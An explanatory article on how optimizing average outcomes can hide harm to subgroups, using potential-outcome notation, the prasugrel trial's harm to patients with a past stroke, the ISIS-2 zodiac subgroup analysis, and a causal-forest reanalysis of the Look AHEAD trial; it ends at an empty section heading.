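# How optimizing average outcomes can hide harm to subgroups in personalized AI

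## How a better average can leave a group worse off

A personalized AI system chooses a treatment, a recommendation or a reply for each person based on its data about them. Developers usually tune such a system to raise an average over all its users or patients, such as mean survival or the mean user rating. That average can rise even when some people end up worse off. Suppose a company updates an AI assistant that has 1,000 users and scores how well each user does before and after. After the update, 900 users score 2 points higher and 100 score 10 points lower. The gains total 1,800 points and the losses 1,000, so the mean rises by 0.8. An update that gave every user 0.8 points would raise the mean by the same amount, so a company that looks only at the mean cannot tell the two updates apart.

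In a 2004 article on evidence-based medicine and "the trouble with averages", Richard Kravitz, Naihua Duan and Joel Braslow argued that a trial's average result can hide the fact that a few patients benefit a lot, many barely benefit and some are harmed. Patients differ in their risk of the disease, how well they respond to treatment, how prone they are to side effects and which results they care about. Someone with a low risk of stroke, for example, has little to gain from a drug that prevents strokes but can still bleed from it. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) extends this warning to language models. Developers train these models on pooled data, and often on a single objective distilled from many people's conflicting judgements, so a model can score well overall but work poorly for rare users or less represented languages.

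### Potential outcomes, effects and policies

An outcome, Y, is the quantity developers use to train or judge a system. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the new treatment and Y(0) without it. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). A user who would score 60 points with the old assistant and 50 with the new one has an individual effect of −10.

The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over the whole population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. For the 1,000 users it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8. The conditional average treatment effect is the same mean among people who share a recorded profile x:

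τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Suppose the company records each user's language, and the 100 users who are worse off are exactly its Portuguese speakers. Then τ is −10 for Portuguese speakers and 2 for everyone else. Statisticians call effects that differ like this, in size or direction, heterogeneous treatment effects.

A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to each profile. Its value, V(π) = E[Y(π(X))], is the mean outcome when everyone receives their assigned action. Updating everyone raises the mean by 0.8 points over keeping the old assistant, while updating everyone except the Portuguese speakers raises it by 1.8.

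Nobody can observe the effect of a change on an individual. The company sees how a user does with one version but never learns how the same user would have done with the other at the same moment. The essay *We all have secret futures* illustrates this with two universes that are identical except that a patient takes the medicine in only one of them. The true effect is the difference between the two, but we have only one universe. Comparing a patient before and after treatment does not solve the problem, because a patient who improved might have improved anyway, or improved more without the drug.

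Randomized trials estimate averages instead. If a coin flip decides who gets the new version, the two groups differ only by chance, and the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect. The same comparison among people who share a profile x estimates τ(x). Bi and colleagues stress that even an exact τ(x) is still a mean over everyone with that profile. The effect on any one of them may be quite different.

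### Why a fully flexible policy harms no recorded group

It may seem that maximizing an average must sacrifice minorities. Under ideal conditions it does not. Write μ(x, a) for the mean outcome of people with profile x under action a, and p(x) for their share of the population. The value of a policy is then a sum over profiles:

V(π) = Σ p(x) · μ(x, π(x))

The action chosen for one profile affects only that profile's term in the sum, so the sum is largest when each profile receives the action with the highest mean outcome for that profile. A larger group, such as all women or everyone over 60, is a collection of profiles. Maximizing the sum therefore gives the group a mean outcome at least as high as any single action given to everyone in it would, even without a fairness requirement.

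Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, makes this argument for doctors, who do best by giving all patients with the same recorded characteristics the care with the highest mean benefit for that group. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, shows that recording an additional characteristic can never lower the value of the best policy. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which here means that choosing the best action for each group and then averaging the results gives at least as much as choosing one action for everyone based on the overall average. Without the language record, the company's best choice improves the mean by max(0, 0.8) = 0.8. With it, the improvement is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

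Manski concludes from this that removing race from clinical risk calculators would harm patients of all races, because doctors would then act on less accurate risk estimates. The physicians he answers had warned that race-adjusted calculators may steer care toward white patients. The mathematics is sound, so the disagreement must be about whether its strong assumptions hold in real clinics. The decision-maker must know every μ(x, a) exactly and be free to treat each profile differently. The outcome must be the one that matters to the patient. One person's treatment must not affect another's result, which is often realistic for non-infectious diseases but fails when, say, two jobseekers compete for the same vacancy. The baseline also matters, because a doctor who can see that a patient is frail may do better than a policy that has only the patient's age.

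### Four causes of subgroup harm

Subgroup harm means that a group identifiable from recorded characteristics does worse on average than it would under a stated baseline. If one person's treatment does not affect others, such harm must have at least one of four causes.

When one policy or one set of model parameters has to serve everyone, the choice with the best total result applies even to people whom another choice would suit better. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 101 people, in which the right prediction is "yes" for 25 young men and 25 old women and "no" for 24 young women and 27 old men. A generic model that ignores age and sex predicts "no" for everybody and makes 50 errors. A personalized model that adds one correction for age and one for sex makes only 24 errors, but they fall on the 24 young women, for whom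 the generic model was right. No pair of separate corrections can fit all four groups, so the model makes the fewest errors by getting the smallest group wrong.

A group may also be too small for anyone to estimate accurately how an action affects it, so the policy can pick the wrong action for it by chance. Suppose 50 members of a group take part in a trial, 25 on each version. The true effect of the new version is to lower their average score by 2 points, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the estimated effect is 10 × √(2/25), or about 2.8 points, so roughly one such trial in four would show a benefit.

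When the data do not show who belongs to the group, the policy must treat its members like everyone else with the same profile. If the 100 users harmed by the update have dyslexia, and the company has never asked about it, all 1,000 users may share one profile with an average effect of 0.8, and the best available policy updates them all. The harm can be detected only when someone records the missing characteristic, as an auditor might with a survey.

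Finally, a policy can raise the measured outcome in every group and still make one of them worse off, because that outcome may not be the same as welfare. Manski discusses a melanoma trial that compared removing lymph nodes with watching them, with survival as the main outcome. Removal can cause lymphoedema, a chronic swelling, which he and Aleksey Tetenov counted as the loss of a fifth of a patient's welfare. Suppose that in some group surgery added 3 percentage points to survival but gave 20 percent of patients lymphoedema. Mean welfare would then fall by 0.01 (0.03 − 0.2 × 0.20 = −0.01). Manski also quotes Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on bias in health algorithms. They found that algorithms "aimed at the wrong target" were far more common than algorithms that had the right target but missed it for underserved groups.

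Curing the rigidity of a shared model tends to bring on the problem of small numbers. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that a personalized model harms no group in its training data if it fits each group as well as a model built for that group alone. A separate model for every group meets that condition, but each one then learns from only a fraction of the people. Their guarantee for people outside the training data requires a group of at least

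n ≥ [4D · log(2n/D + 1) + log(8/δ)] / ε²

members, where D measures the flexibility of the model class, δ is the accepted risk of being wrong and ε is the group's gain in the training data. With D = 10, a gain of ten percentage points and a 5 percent risk, that comes to about 36,000 people. The formula covers the worst case and real problems usually need far fewer, but the ε² matters in practice too: half the gain takes roughly four times the people.

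Searching through many small groups adds the opposite error, false alarms. If a treatment does nothing in 20 separate groups and each is tested at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Bi and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise called partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a group with few data toward the overall average but lets the estimate for a group with plenty of data differ from it. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can also hide a small group that really is different.

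*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) offers a way to find out which cause is at work by splitting a group's expected prediction error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the error that remains because the model is too rigid to fit the group, variance is the error that comes from which people happened to be in the training data, and noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded variables. These match the shared model, the small group and the missing characteristic, and the respective remedies are a more flexible model, more people from the group, and new variables. If two groups differ in noise, no model can equalize their errors without new information or a deliberate loss of accuracy for one of them. Plotting a group's error against the number of people in the training data can show whether more data would help.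 If the curve has flattened out well above zero, adding more people of the same kind will not help much. Chen and colleagues set aside historical bias in the recorded outcomes, and their method cannot detect a wrong target because it treats the recorded outcome as the truth.

### Harm and smaller gains

Chen and colleagues compare the errors of two groups with each other, which doesn't show whether either group was harmed. Measuring harm requires comparing each group's results with a baseline, such as the old assistant, standard medical care, or a model without personal data. If an update raises one group's score by 5 points and another's by 1, the second group gains less, but neither is worse off than before.

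Another example from Suriyakumar and colleagues shows how much the baseline matters. A personalized model for groups A and B can use only one of two medical features, and the developer picks the one that gives fewer errors overall.

| Model | Errors in group A (60 people) | Errors in group B (75 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Personalized, first feature | 20 | 5 | 25 |
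| Personalized, second feature | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The developer chooses the first feature. Group A as a whole does no worse than under the generic model, but it has ten more errors than it would have had with the second feature. Suriyakumar and colleagues want every group to do at least as well under a personalized model as it would under the generic model, and at least as well as it would with the predictions meant for any other group. A group that fails the second condition would get better predictions if its members misreported which group they belong to. Neither condition requires equal results across groups. Equality alone is not a sufficient test, because a developer can also close a gap by making predictions worse for the group that was doing well.

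### Subgroup harm and individual harm

Individual harm is a worse result for one person than that person would have had under the baseline. If a group's average effect is negative, at least some of its members have suffered individual harm, but members can also be harmed when the average effect is zero or positive. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines an experiment in which users see version A or version B of a product, and half of each group click. Changing from A to B may have affected no one, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker. The data would look the same in both cases. He concludes that a change with zero average effect should not be called harmless.

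*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out that comparing averages within recorded groups can still hide harm to individuals. Its example is KEYNOTE-189, a lung cancer trial in which adding the drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy improved survival. Severe side effects occurred in 67.2 percent of patients who got the drug and 65.8 percent of those who got a placebo instead. The 1.4-point difference does not show how many patients had a severe side effect because of the drug, since the drug may have prevented one in other patients. For the same reason, the best policy in the earlier argument may harm many individuals even though it harms no recorded group. Data can usually give only a range for how many.

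Whether anyone should try to minimize that number is disputed. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue against it with an invented case of three options for latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects). Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest keep the latent infection (4). Strong antibiotics leave half the patients with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) and cure the other half with side effects (5). Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form (3). At least half of all patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who keeps switching to whichever option harms fewer people than it helps therefore ends up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though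 at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment.

The mean rank is 3.5 for all three options, so comparing averages shows no harm from any of them and cannot produce a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud prefer averages for that reason, and because a head count treats a slightly worse result the same as a death. Their argument against using a head count to rank treatments is convincing. It is weaker against the use Kallus has in mind, which is to flag a change that may hurt many people before anyone adopts it because of its average.

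## Prasugrel: a heart drug that harmed patients with a past stroke

The heart drug prasugrel is a real case much like the invented assistant update, which had many small gains and a few large losses. Prasugrel prevents blood clots by stopping platelets from clumping. In TRITON-TIMI 38, a trial of 13,608 heart patients, it gave better results on average than the standard drug. But it did net harm among the 518 patients who had already had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain.

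### The trial and its average result

*Prasugrel versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Wiviott, Braunwald and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial at 707 sites in 30 countries, paid for by prasugrel's makers. Every patient had had a heart attack or unstable angina and was about to have a procedure to open a blocked coronary artery. The investigators randomly assigned 6,813 patients to prasugrel and 6,795 to clopidogrel, the standard drug, without telling patients or doctors who got which. Nearly all patients also took aspirin. Follow-up lasted 6 to 15 months.

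The main outcome combined death from cardiovascular causes, nonfatal heart attack and nonfatal stroke. It occurred in 643 patients on prasugrel (an estimated 9.9 percent over 15 months) and 781 on clopidogrel (12.1 percent). The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups, was 0.81 (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.90), so prasugrel cut the rate by about 19 percent. Almost all of the reduction came from fewer nonfatal heart attacks.

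Prasugrel, the stronger drug, also caused more bleeding. Major bleeding unrelated to bypass surgery occurred in 146 patients on prasugrel and 111 on clopidogrel. It killed 21 patients on prasugrel and 5 on clopidogrel. Wiviott and colleagues calculated that giving 1,000 patients prasugrel instead of clopidogrel would prevent 23 heart attacks and cause 6 major bleeds. They had also planned a net outcome that combined deaths from any cause, heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds. This outcome occurred in 12.2 percent of patients on prasugrel and 13.9 percent on clopidogrel, so it also favoured prasugrel.

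### How the average hid the harm

Because prasugrel prevented clots but caused bleeding, the investigators looked for patients in whom the bleeding might outweigh the benefit. They found no net benefit in patients aged 75 or over (hazard ratio 0.99) or in those who weighed less than 60 kg (1.03). They found net harm in patients with an earlier stroke or TIA (1.54, 1.02 to 2.32).

| Patients | Events on prasugrel | Events on clopidogrel | Difference |
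|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke or TIA | 57 of 262 (21.8%) | 39 of 256 (15.2%) | +6.5 points |
| Everyone else | 727 of 6,551 (11.1%) | 854 of 6,539 (13.1%) | −2.0 points |
| All patients | 784 of 6,813 (11.5%) | 893 of 6,795 (13.1%) | −1.6 points |

The harm per patient in the small group was more than three times the benefit per patient in the large one. But the small group made up only 3.8 percent of the trial, so it barely moved the average:

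0.038 × 6.5 + 0.962 × (−1.96) = 0.25 − 1.89 = −1.64

Including patients with a past stroke lowered the average benefit from 1.96 percentage points to 1.64. The overall benefit would have disappeared only if prasugrel had raised their event rate by about 50 percentage points, from 15 percent to 65 percent.

The overall figures for stroke are even more misleading. Nonfatal strokes occurred in 61 patients on prasugrel and 60 on clopidogrel. Unger (2009), in *Summary Review*, an assessment for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), splits these numbers by medical history. Patients without an earlier stroke or TIA had 46 nonfatal strokes on prasugrel and 58 on clopidogrel, while patients with an earlier stroke or TIA had 15 on prasugrel and 2 on clopidogrel. When fatal strokes are included, 6.5 percent of the patients with this history who took prasugrel had a stroke, compared with 1.2 percent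 of those who took clopidogrel.

### Why the finding was credible

A common mistake is to test each group separately and then compare the verdicts. A drug that works equally well in everyone can easily have a "significant" effect in 13,000 patients and a "non-significant" one in 500, simply because the smaller group gives a noisier estimate. An interaction test avoids this by asking whether the two effects differ from each other by more than chance would explain. The published hazard ratios and confidence intervals are enough for an approximate version. The test takes the difference between the logarithms of the two hazard ratios, 1.54 and 0.84, and divides it by its standard error:

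z = (ln 1.54 − ln 0.84) / √(0.210² + 0.052²) = 0.606 / 0.216 ≈ 2.8

If prasugrel had the same relative effect in both groups, a gap at least this large would occur in about 1 in 200 trials. Wiviott and colleagues, using the full data, report a P value of 0.006.

The strength of this finding depends on how many groups the researchers examined. They call their search post hoc and exploratory, and Unger examined roughly 20 characteristics, including age, sex, weight, diabetes, kidney function and other medicines. Only a history of stroke or TIA clearly reversed the result. Twenty is not a small number of comparisons, but it is far fewer than the thousands of combinations a data-driven search can try.

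Doctors also had a reason to suspect beforehand that prasugrel might harm this group. Blood vessels damaged by a stroke may bleed again, and an earlier trial in stroke patients had linked a combination of two antiplatelet drugs to more bleeding in the brain. Because of this risk, TRITON-TIMI 38 excluded anyone who had ever had a bleeding stroke, or any stroke in the previous three months. Even with these exclusions, six patients in the group had bleeding in or around the brain on prasugrel, and none did on clopidogrel. But bleeding explains only part of the harm. Of the 17 strokes on prasugrel, 11 came from clots, compared with 3 on clopidogrel, although a stronger anti-clotting drug should prevent such strokes. Chance may have exaggerated the difference.

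Most of the other outcomes were also worse on prasugrel. Patients in the group had more major bleeds on prasugrel than on clopidogrel (14 against 6) and slightly more nonfatal heart attacks (29 against 25). They had fewer cardiovascular deaths on prasugrel (9 against 15), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The agreement between outcomes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the combined outcomes count many of the same strokes and bleeds.

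Later trials give some support to the finding that prasugrel harms patients with a past stroke. According to the review *Targeting von Willebrand Factor in Ischaemic Stroke*, another antiplatelet drug, vorapaxar, raised the risk of bleeding inside the skull about two and a half times in these patients, and regulators contraindicated it for them too. In a Japanese trial of 3,747 stroke patients, prasugrel showed no advantage over clopidogrel. That is a reason not to prescribe prasugrel to stroke patients, but it does not confirm that the drug harms them.

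### What regulators did

The FDA approved prasugrel in 2009 under the brand name Effient. An advisory committee had voted unanimously that its benefits outweighed its risks, as The Hospitalist reported. Unger still recommended a contraindication, an instruction not to use the drug, for anyone with an earlier stroke or TIA. He found the evidence that prasugrel causes strokes in these patients more persuasive than the evidence that it prevents them in others. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the official label, includes the contraindication and repeats it in a boxed warning. Health Canada's *Summary Basis of Decision for Effient* also lists the contraindication, and the copy of the US label that DrugCentral held in 2026 still has the warning.

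The FDA's advice is weaker for groups with weaker evidence. It suggests that doctors consider half the daily dose for patients under 60 kg, though nobody had tested whether that dose was safe or effective. It generally advises against prasugrel for patients aged 75 or older, except those with diabetes or a previous heart attack. Among older patients with diabetes, 14.9 percent had a main-outcome event on prasugrel and 21.8 percent on clopidogrel, compared with 16.4 and 15.3 percent among those without diabetes. The exception is based on small divisions of the older subgroup, and the FDA urges caution about it.

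Approval with a contraindication changes the policy from "prasugrel for everyone" to "prasugrel for everyone except patients with a past stroke". By the trial's counts, this exception would prevent about 25 more serious events per 10,000 patients, raising the overall reduction from 164 to 189. AI developers can impose the same kind of exclusion as a constraint in training.

Withholding prasugrel from patients with a past stroke did not require certainty that it harmed them. Suppose the drug either harms these patients as much as the trial suggested or helps them as much as it helps everyone else. Withholding it prevents 6.5 events per 100 patients if it harms them and leads to 2.0 more events per 100 if it helps them, so withholding is the better choice if the probability of harm is above roughly one in four. If the true harm is only half as large, the threshold is still below 40 percent.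 Clopidogrel was available as an alternative, which limited the downside of withholding prasugrel.

### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

A deliberately absurd analysis from another heart trial, ISIS-2, shows how easily such a finding can be false. The trial randomly assigned about 17,000 patients with a suspected heart attack to a month of aspirin or no aspirin. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that 804 of 8,587 patients on aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, against 1,016 of 8,600 without it. When the investigators submitted the results, editors at *The Lancet* wanted a table of subgroups. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the investigators agreed on the condition that the table's first line compared patients by birth sign.

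The researchers divided the patients by zodiac sign and combined the two signs with the least promising results, Libra and Gemini. Among these patients, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without. Among patients born under the other ten signs, there were 654 deaths with aspirin and 869 without. Aspirin seemed to do nothing for Libras and Geminis but to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

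Such patterns easily arise by chance. Each astrological sign had about 1,430 patients and 150 deaths. If aspirin works equally well for every sign, any one sign has about a 7 percent chance of showing no benefit or apparent harm, and there is about a 56 percent chance that at least one of the 12 will show this.

An interaction test would not have exposed the mistake. If each sign had similar numbers of patients with and without aspirin, comparing Libra and Gemini with the other ten signs gives a P value of about 0.01. But the investigators picked this pair from 66 possible pairs after seeing the results. Multiplying the P value by 66, a standard but crude correction, gives about 0.7, which is no evidence that aspirin's effect differed between the two groups of signs.

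The P value for prasugrel and past stroke, 0.006, is not much more striking than the one for the zodiac. The two findings differ mostly in how well knowledge from outside the data supports them. Cardiologists were already worried about bleeding in the brain after a stroke, but nobody has a reason to think that a June birthday changes how aspirin works.

Medical plausibility is an unreliable filter, though, because people can find a biological explanation for almost any difference between patients. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin after a TIA, in which a subgroup analysis suggested that the drug did not help women, who made up only 179 of the 585 patients. Because of that result, the FDA approved aspirin for preventing strokes after a TIA only in men, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998. A false subgroup finding can therefore harm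 a group by denying it a treatment that works.

Peto concludes that doctors and regulators pay far too much attention to differences between subgroups. He would take a single subgroup analysis more seriously if the investigators had specified it in advance and predicted the direction of the difference. Otherwise, he would usually assume that a treatment reduces risk by about the same proportion in everyone, and use patients' absolute risk to decide who would benefit enough to be treated. This rule is sensible for aspirin, where the apparent differences between zodiac signs were due to chance. But a doctor applying it to prasugrel would have had reason to expect patients with a past stroke to benefit more than most, because their risk was higher.

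### Too few comparisons or too many

When a treatment does nothing, testing 20 groups at the 5 percent level carries a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). About half of all false alarms suggest benefit and half suggest harm, so the chance that at least one group falsely appears harmed is about 40 percent (1 − 0.975²⁰). These calculations assume the tests are independent. Real subgroups overlap, because older patients are more likely to have had a stroke, for example, so the true figures differ somewhat.

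The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts only if its P value is below 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5 percent. The finding on past stroke had a P value of 0.006, so it would not have counted. If the true difference between the groups were as large as the one observed, a trial of this size would detect it about 80 percent of the time at the ordinary threshold, but only about 42 percent of the time at the corrected one.

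A new trial can sometimes show whether a subgroup finding is real. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* gives two examples. Pooled data suggested that alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, still works three to four and a half hours after a stroke, and a further trial confirmed it. Pooled data also suggested that glyceryl trinitrate helps when given within six hours, but a trial that treated patients before they reached hospital found no benefit. Such trials are harder to justify when the first result suggests harm, because researchers would have to give the treatment to the people it may injure.

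Testing fewer groups avoids most false alarms but leaves some patients unexamined. The main subgroup chart in the prasugrel paper covers seven characteristics, including age, sex and diabetes, and none showed a significant interaction. A history of stroke was not among them, so investigators who had stopped there would have reported a consistent benefit and missed the harm.

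## The Look AHEAD trial: searching for harmed patients with a causal forest

The prasugrel team looked at one characteristic at a time, from a fairly short list. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that can search dozens of characteristics at once, including combinations doctors would not think to list. In 2017, Aaron Baum and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York used one to reanalyse Look AHEAD, a trial of weight loss in people with type 2 diabetes that had found no average effect on heart disease. They concluded that the programme had helped about 85 percent of patients and harmed the other 15 percent. Other researchers have since searched the same data and found different harmed groups, or none.

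### The trial and its neutral result

The trial, as described in *Association of Lifestyle Intervention With Risk for Cardiovascular Events* (Bancks, Pilla and colleagues, 2023), enrolled 5,145 overweight or obese adults with type 2 diabetes at 16 US clinics between 2001 and 2004. About half were randomly assigned to an intensive programme that aimed for a loss of at least 7 percent of body weight. They were given a daily limit of 1,200 to 1,800 calories, a target of at least 175 minutes of exercise a week, and weekly counselling for the first six months. The control group could attend three educational sessions a year at first, and later one a year.

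The main outcome combined death from cardiovascular causes, nonfatal heart attack, nonfatal stroke and hospital admission for angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart). The investigators added angina two years into the trial because patients were having fewer events than expected.

By the end, patients in the programme weighed 6.0 percent less than at the start, compared with 3.5 percent less in the control group. But 403 of them had a main-outcome event, compared with 418 controls. The hazard ratio was 0.95 (95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.09), and the programme ended in 2012 because it had little prospect of showing a benefit. An average effect this close to zero does not rule out that the programme helped some patients and harmed others.

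Most researchers who have looked for such differences used a public dataset with 4,901 of the 5,145 patients. Gong, Salim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impact of eligibility for diabetes remission on response to intensive lifestyle intervention* that this dataset leaves out clinics with many Native American participants. If the programme affected those patients differently, most of the reanalyses could not detect it.

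### How a causal forest works

Susan Athey and Guido Imbens developed causal trees, and Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, combined them into causal forests. Julie Tibshirani later worked with Wager and Athey on the version in the widely used software package grf. A causal forest estimates τ(x), the average treatment effect among people with profile x. Hardly any two patients share a whole profile when dozens of characteristics are recorded, so the forest uses the data to identify which characteristics matter.

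A tree divides patients by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are under 60. An ordinary decision tree uses the question that best separates patients who had an event from patients who did not. A causal tree uses the question that best separates patients by the effect of the treatment. In the version that Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data*, describe, the algorithm tries many possible splits and keeps the one with the highest value of

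n_L · n_R · (τ̂_L − τ̂_R)²

Here n_L and n_R are the numbers of patients on the two sides of the split, and τ̂_L and τ̂_R are the estimated effects on each side. Multiplying by the group sizes favours even splits, which is useful because very small groups often show extreme effects by chance.

Suppose a tree starts with 40 patients, half of them in a weight-loss programme, and can split them by self-rated health or by age.

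| Possible split | Group | Events in programme | Events in control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated health | Good | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −0.3 |
| Self-rated health | Poor | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | +0.2 |
| Age | Under 60 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| Age | 60 or over | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | −0.1 |

The split by health has a score of 20 × 20 × (−0.3 − 0.2)² = 100, and the split by age has a score of 20 × 20 × (0 + 0.1)² = 4, so the causal tree splits by health. An ordinary tree would split by age, because 11 of the 20 older patients had an event and only 2 of the 20 younger ones did. The causal tree algorithm then divides each new group in the same way until the groups become too small. The final groups are the tree's leaves.

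**Honest estimation.** An algorithm that picks the largest of many differences will often pick one that is large by chance. Causal trees therefore use one part of the data to choose the splits and another part to estimate the effects, which statisticians call honest estimation. Suppose we estimate the effects on another 40 patients. Among those in good health, 2 of 10 in the programme and 3 of 10 controls had an event. Among those in poor health, 4 of 10 did in each arm. The honest estimates are −0.1 for patients in good health and 0 for those in poor health, so the apparent harm to patients in poor health has disappeared.

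**Averaging over trees.** A single tree depends heavily on which patients happened to land in which part of the data. Duong, Senadeera and colleagues (2024), in *Utilising causal inference methods to estimate effects and strategise interventions*, warn that another random division can produce different groups. A forest therefore contains hundreds or thousands of trees, each grown on a random sample of the patients. For a new patient with profile x, it gives every earlier patient i a weight:

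α_i(x) = (1/B) · Σ_b [1 / (patients in x's leaf of tree b), if i is one of them, otherwise 0]

B is the number of trees, and the weights use only patients from the estimating part of each tree's data. Suppose a forest has two trees, and the new patient falls into a leaf with 4 patients in the first tree and a leaf with 5 in the second. Someone in both leaves gets a weight of (1/4 + 1/5)/2 = 0.225, someone in only the first gets 0.125, and someone in neither gets 0. The weights add up to 1. Patients who often share a leaf with the new patient resemble that patient in the characteristics that seem to change the effect.

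**Subtracting what was predictable.** Even in a randomized trial, the treated patients in a small leaf may have been at higher risk from the start. The algorithm therefore predicts each patient's outcome, m̂, and chance of treatment, p̂, from their characteristics, using only trees that did not include that patient. It subtracts both predictions and works with what is left, the residuals:

τ̂(x) = Σ α_i(x) · (W_i − p̂_i) · (Y_i − m̂_i) / Σ α_i(x) · (W_i − p̂_i)²

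W is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. As an example, four patients have equal weights in a trial where everyone had a 50 percent chance of treatment.

| Patient | W − p̂ | Outcome (1 = event) | Predicted risk | Y − m̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, treated | +0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| B, treated | +0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| C, control | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| D, control | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

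A plain comparison gives an effect of +0.5, because one of the two treated patients had an event and neither control did. With the residuals, the top of the formula is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 and the bottom is 4 × 0.25 = 1 (the equal weights cancel out). The estimated effect falls to +0.1 because the treated patients were much more likely to have an event anyway. Subtracting p̂ makes little difference in a trial like this, but it matters a lot when doctors choose whom to treat.

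Wager and Athey proved that, as the number of patients grows, the forest's estimate for a given profile approaches a normal distribution centred on the true effect. This requires that treatment be as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, which randomization guarantees. A 95 percent confidence interval is then the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error reflects how much the estimate would change if the trees had used different patients.

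That guarantee covers only a profile chosen in advance, not the worst-looking group in a finished forest, because almost every patient's data was used to choose the splits in some of the trees. Van Vogt and colleagues ran into this problem in a trial of two drugs for septic shock with 408 patients. Their forest most often split first on blood potassium. Among patients above 4.68 mmol/L, survival was 25.7 percentage points lower with the newer approach (14.6 to 36.8). That interval is far from zero, but a test of whether the forest had found any real variation in the effect gave a P value of 0.124. Two simpler methods also picked out potassium, so the pattern may be real. But Van Vogt and colleagues warn that their interval is probably too narrow, since the same patients were used to find the group and to measure the effect in it.

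### The patients who may have been harmed

Baum and colleagues guarded against this by keeping half the patients out of the search. They trained a causal forest on 2,450 randomly chosen patients, using 84 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial. According to Healio's *Look AHEAD* (2017), the forest divided the patients into six groups, and two characteristics mattered most: HbA1c, a blood test of average blood sugar over the previous few months, and a self-rated general health score from a questionnaire. The researchers then tested the result on the other 2,451 patients.

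| Group in the test half | Patients | Events in programme | Events in control | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c below 6.8% and health score below 48 | 350 (14%) | 27 of 171 (15.8%) | 15 of 179 (8.4%) | +7.4 points (0.6 to 14.2) |
| Everyone else | 2,101 (86%) | 167 of 1,046 (16.0%) | 205 of 1,055 (19.4%) | −3.5 points (−6.7 to −0.2) |

These counts give a risk ratio of 1.9 (1.04 to 3.4) for patients whose diabetes was well controlled but who rated their health as poor, and 0.82 (0.68 to 0.99) for everyone else. The two effects differ by 10.9 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.9, so z is about 2.8, roughly the same as for prasugrel and past stroke. The evidence is better than that for most subgroup findings in one respect, because the researchers defined the group using data from other patients.

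The evidence of harm is still fragile, because the first group had only 42 events in total, and moving seven of them from the programme to the control arm would erase the difference. Baum and colleagues give a P value of 0.003 for the harm, but the counts and the interval imply about 0.03.

Only 8.4 percent of the control patients in this group had an event, less than half the rate among the other controls. In the full trial, about 13 percent of patients with an HbA1c of 6.8 percent or lower had an event, and people who rate their health as poor would normally be expected to do worse than that. This group's patients in the programme had about the same event rate as the programme's other patients. Much of the apparent harm could therefore be explained by the controls having unusually few events by chance.

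The two halves of the data came from a random division of the trial, so their overall results also differed by chance. In the training half, 199 of 1,231 patients in the programme and 186 of 1,219 controls had an event, so the programme looked slightly harmful (+0.9 percentage points). In the test half it looked helpful (−1.9 points). Over all 4,901 patients the difference was −0.5 points, which suggests that the benefit to the majority is smaller than it appeared in the test half.

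Mount Sinai's press release (2017) greatly overstated these results by announcing that 85 percent of the patients had experienced a significant reduction in cardiovascular illness and death. The researchers found a lower average risk in a group that made up about 85 percent of the patients. They estimated that about 29 people in that group would have to follow the programme for nearly ten years to prevent one event, so most of them would have had the same result without it.

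The press release also noted that patients in the smaller group exercised less than the programme required and their blood sugar and blood pressure improved less. This could explain why they did not benefit, but not why they would do worse than similar patients who were never offered the programme.

### Other searches of the same data

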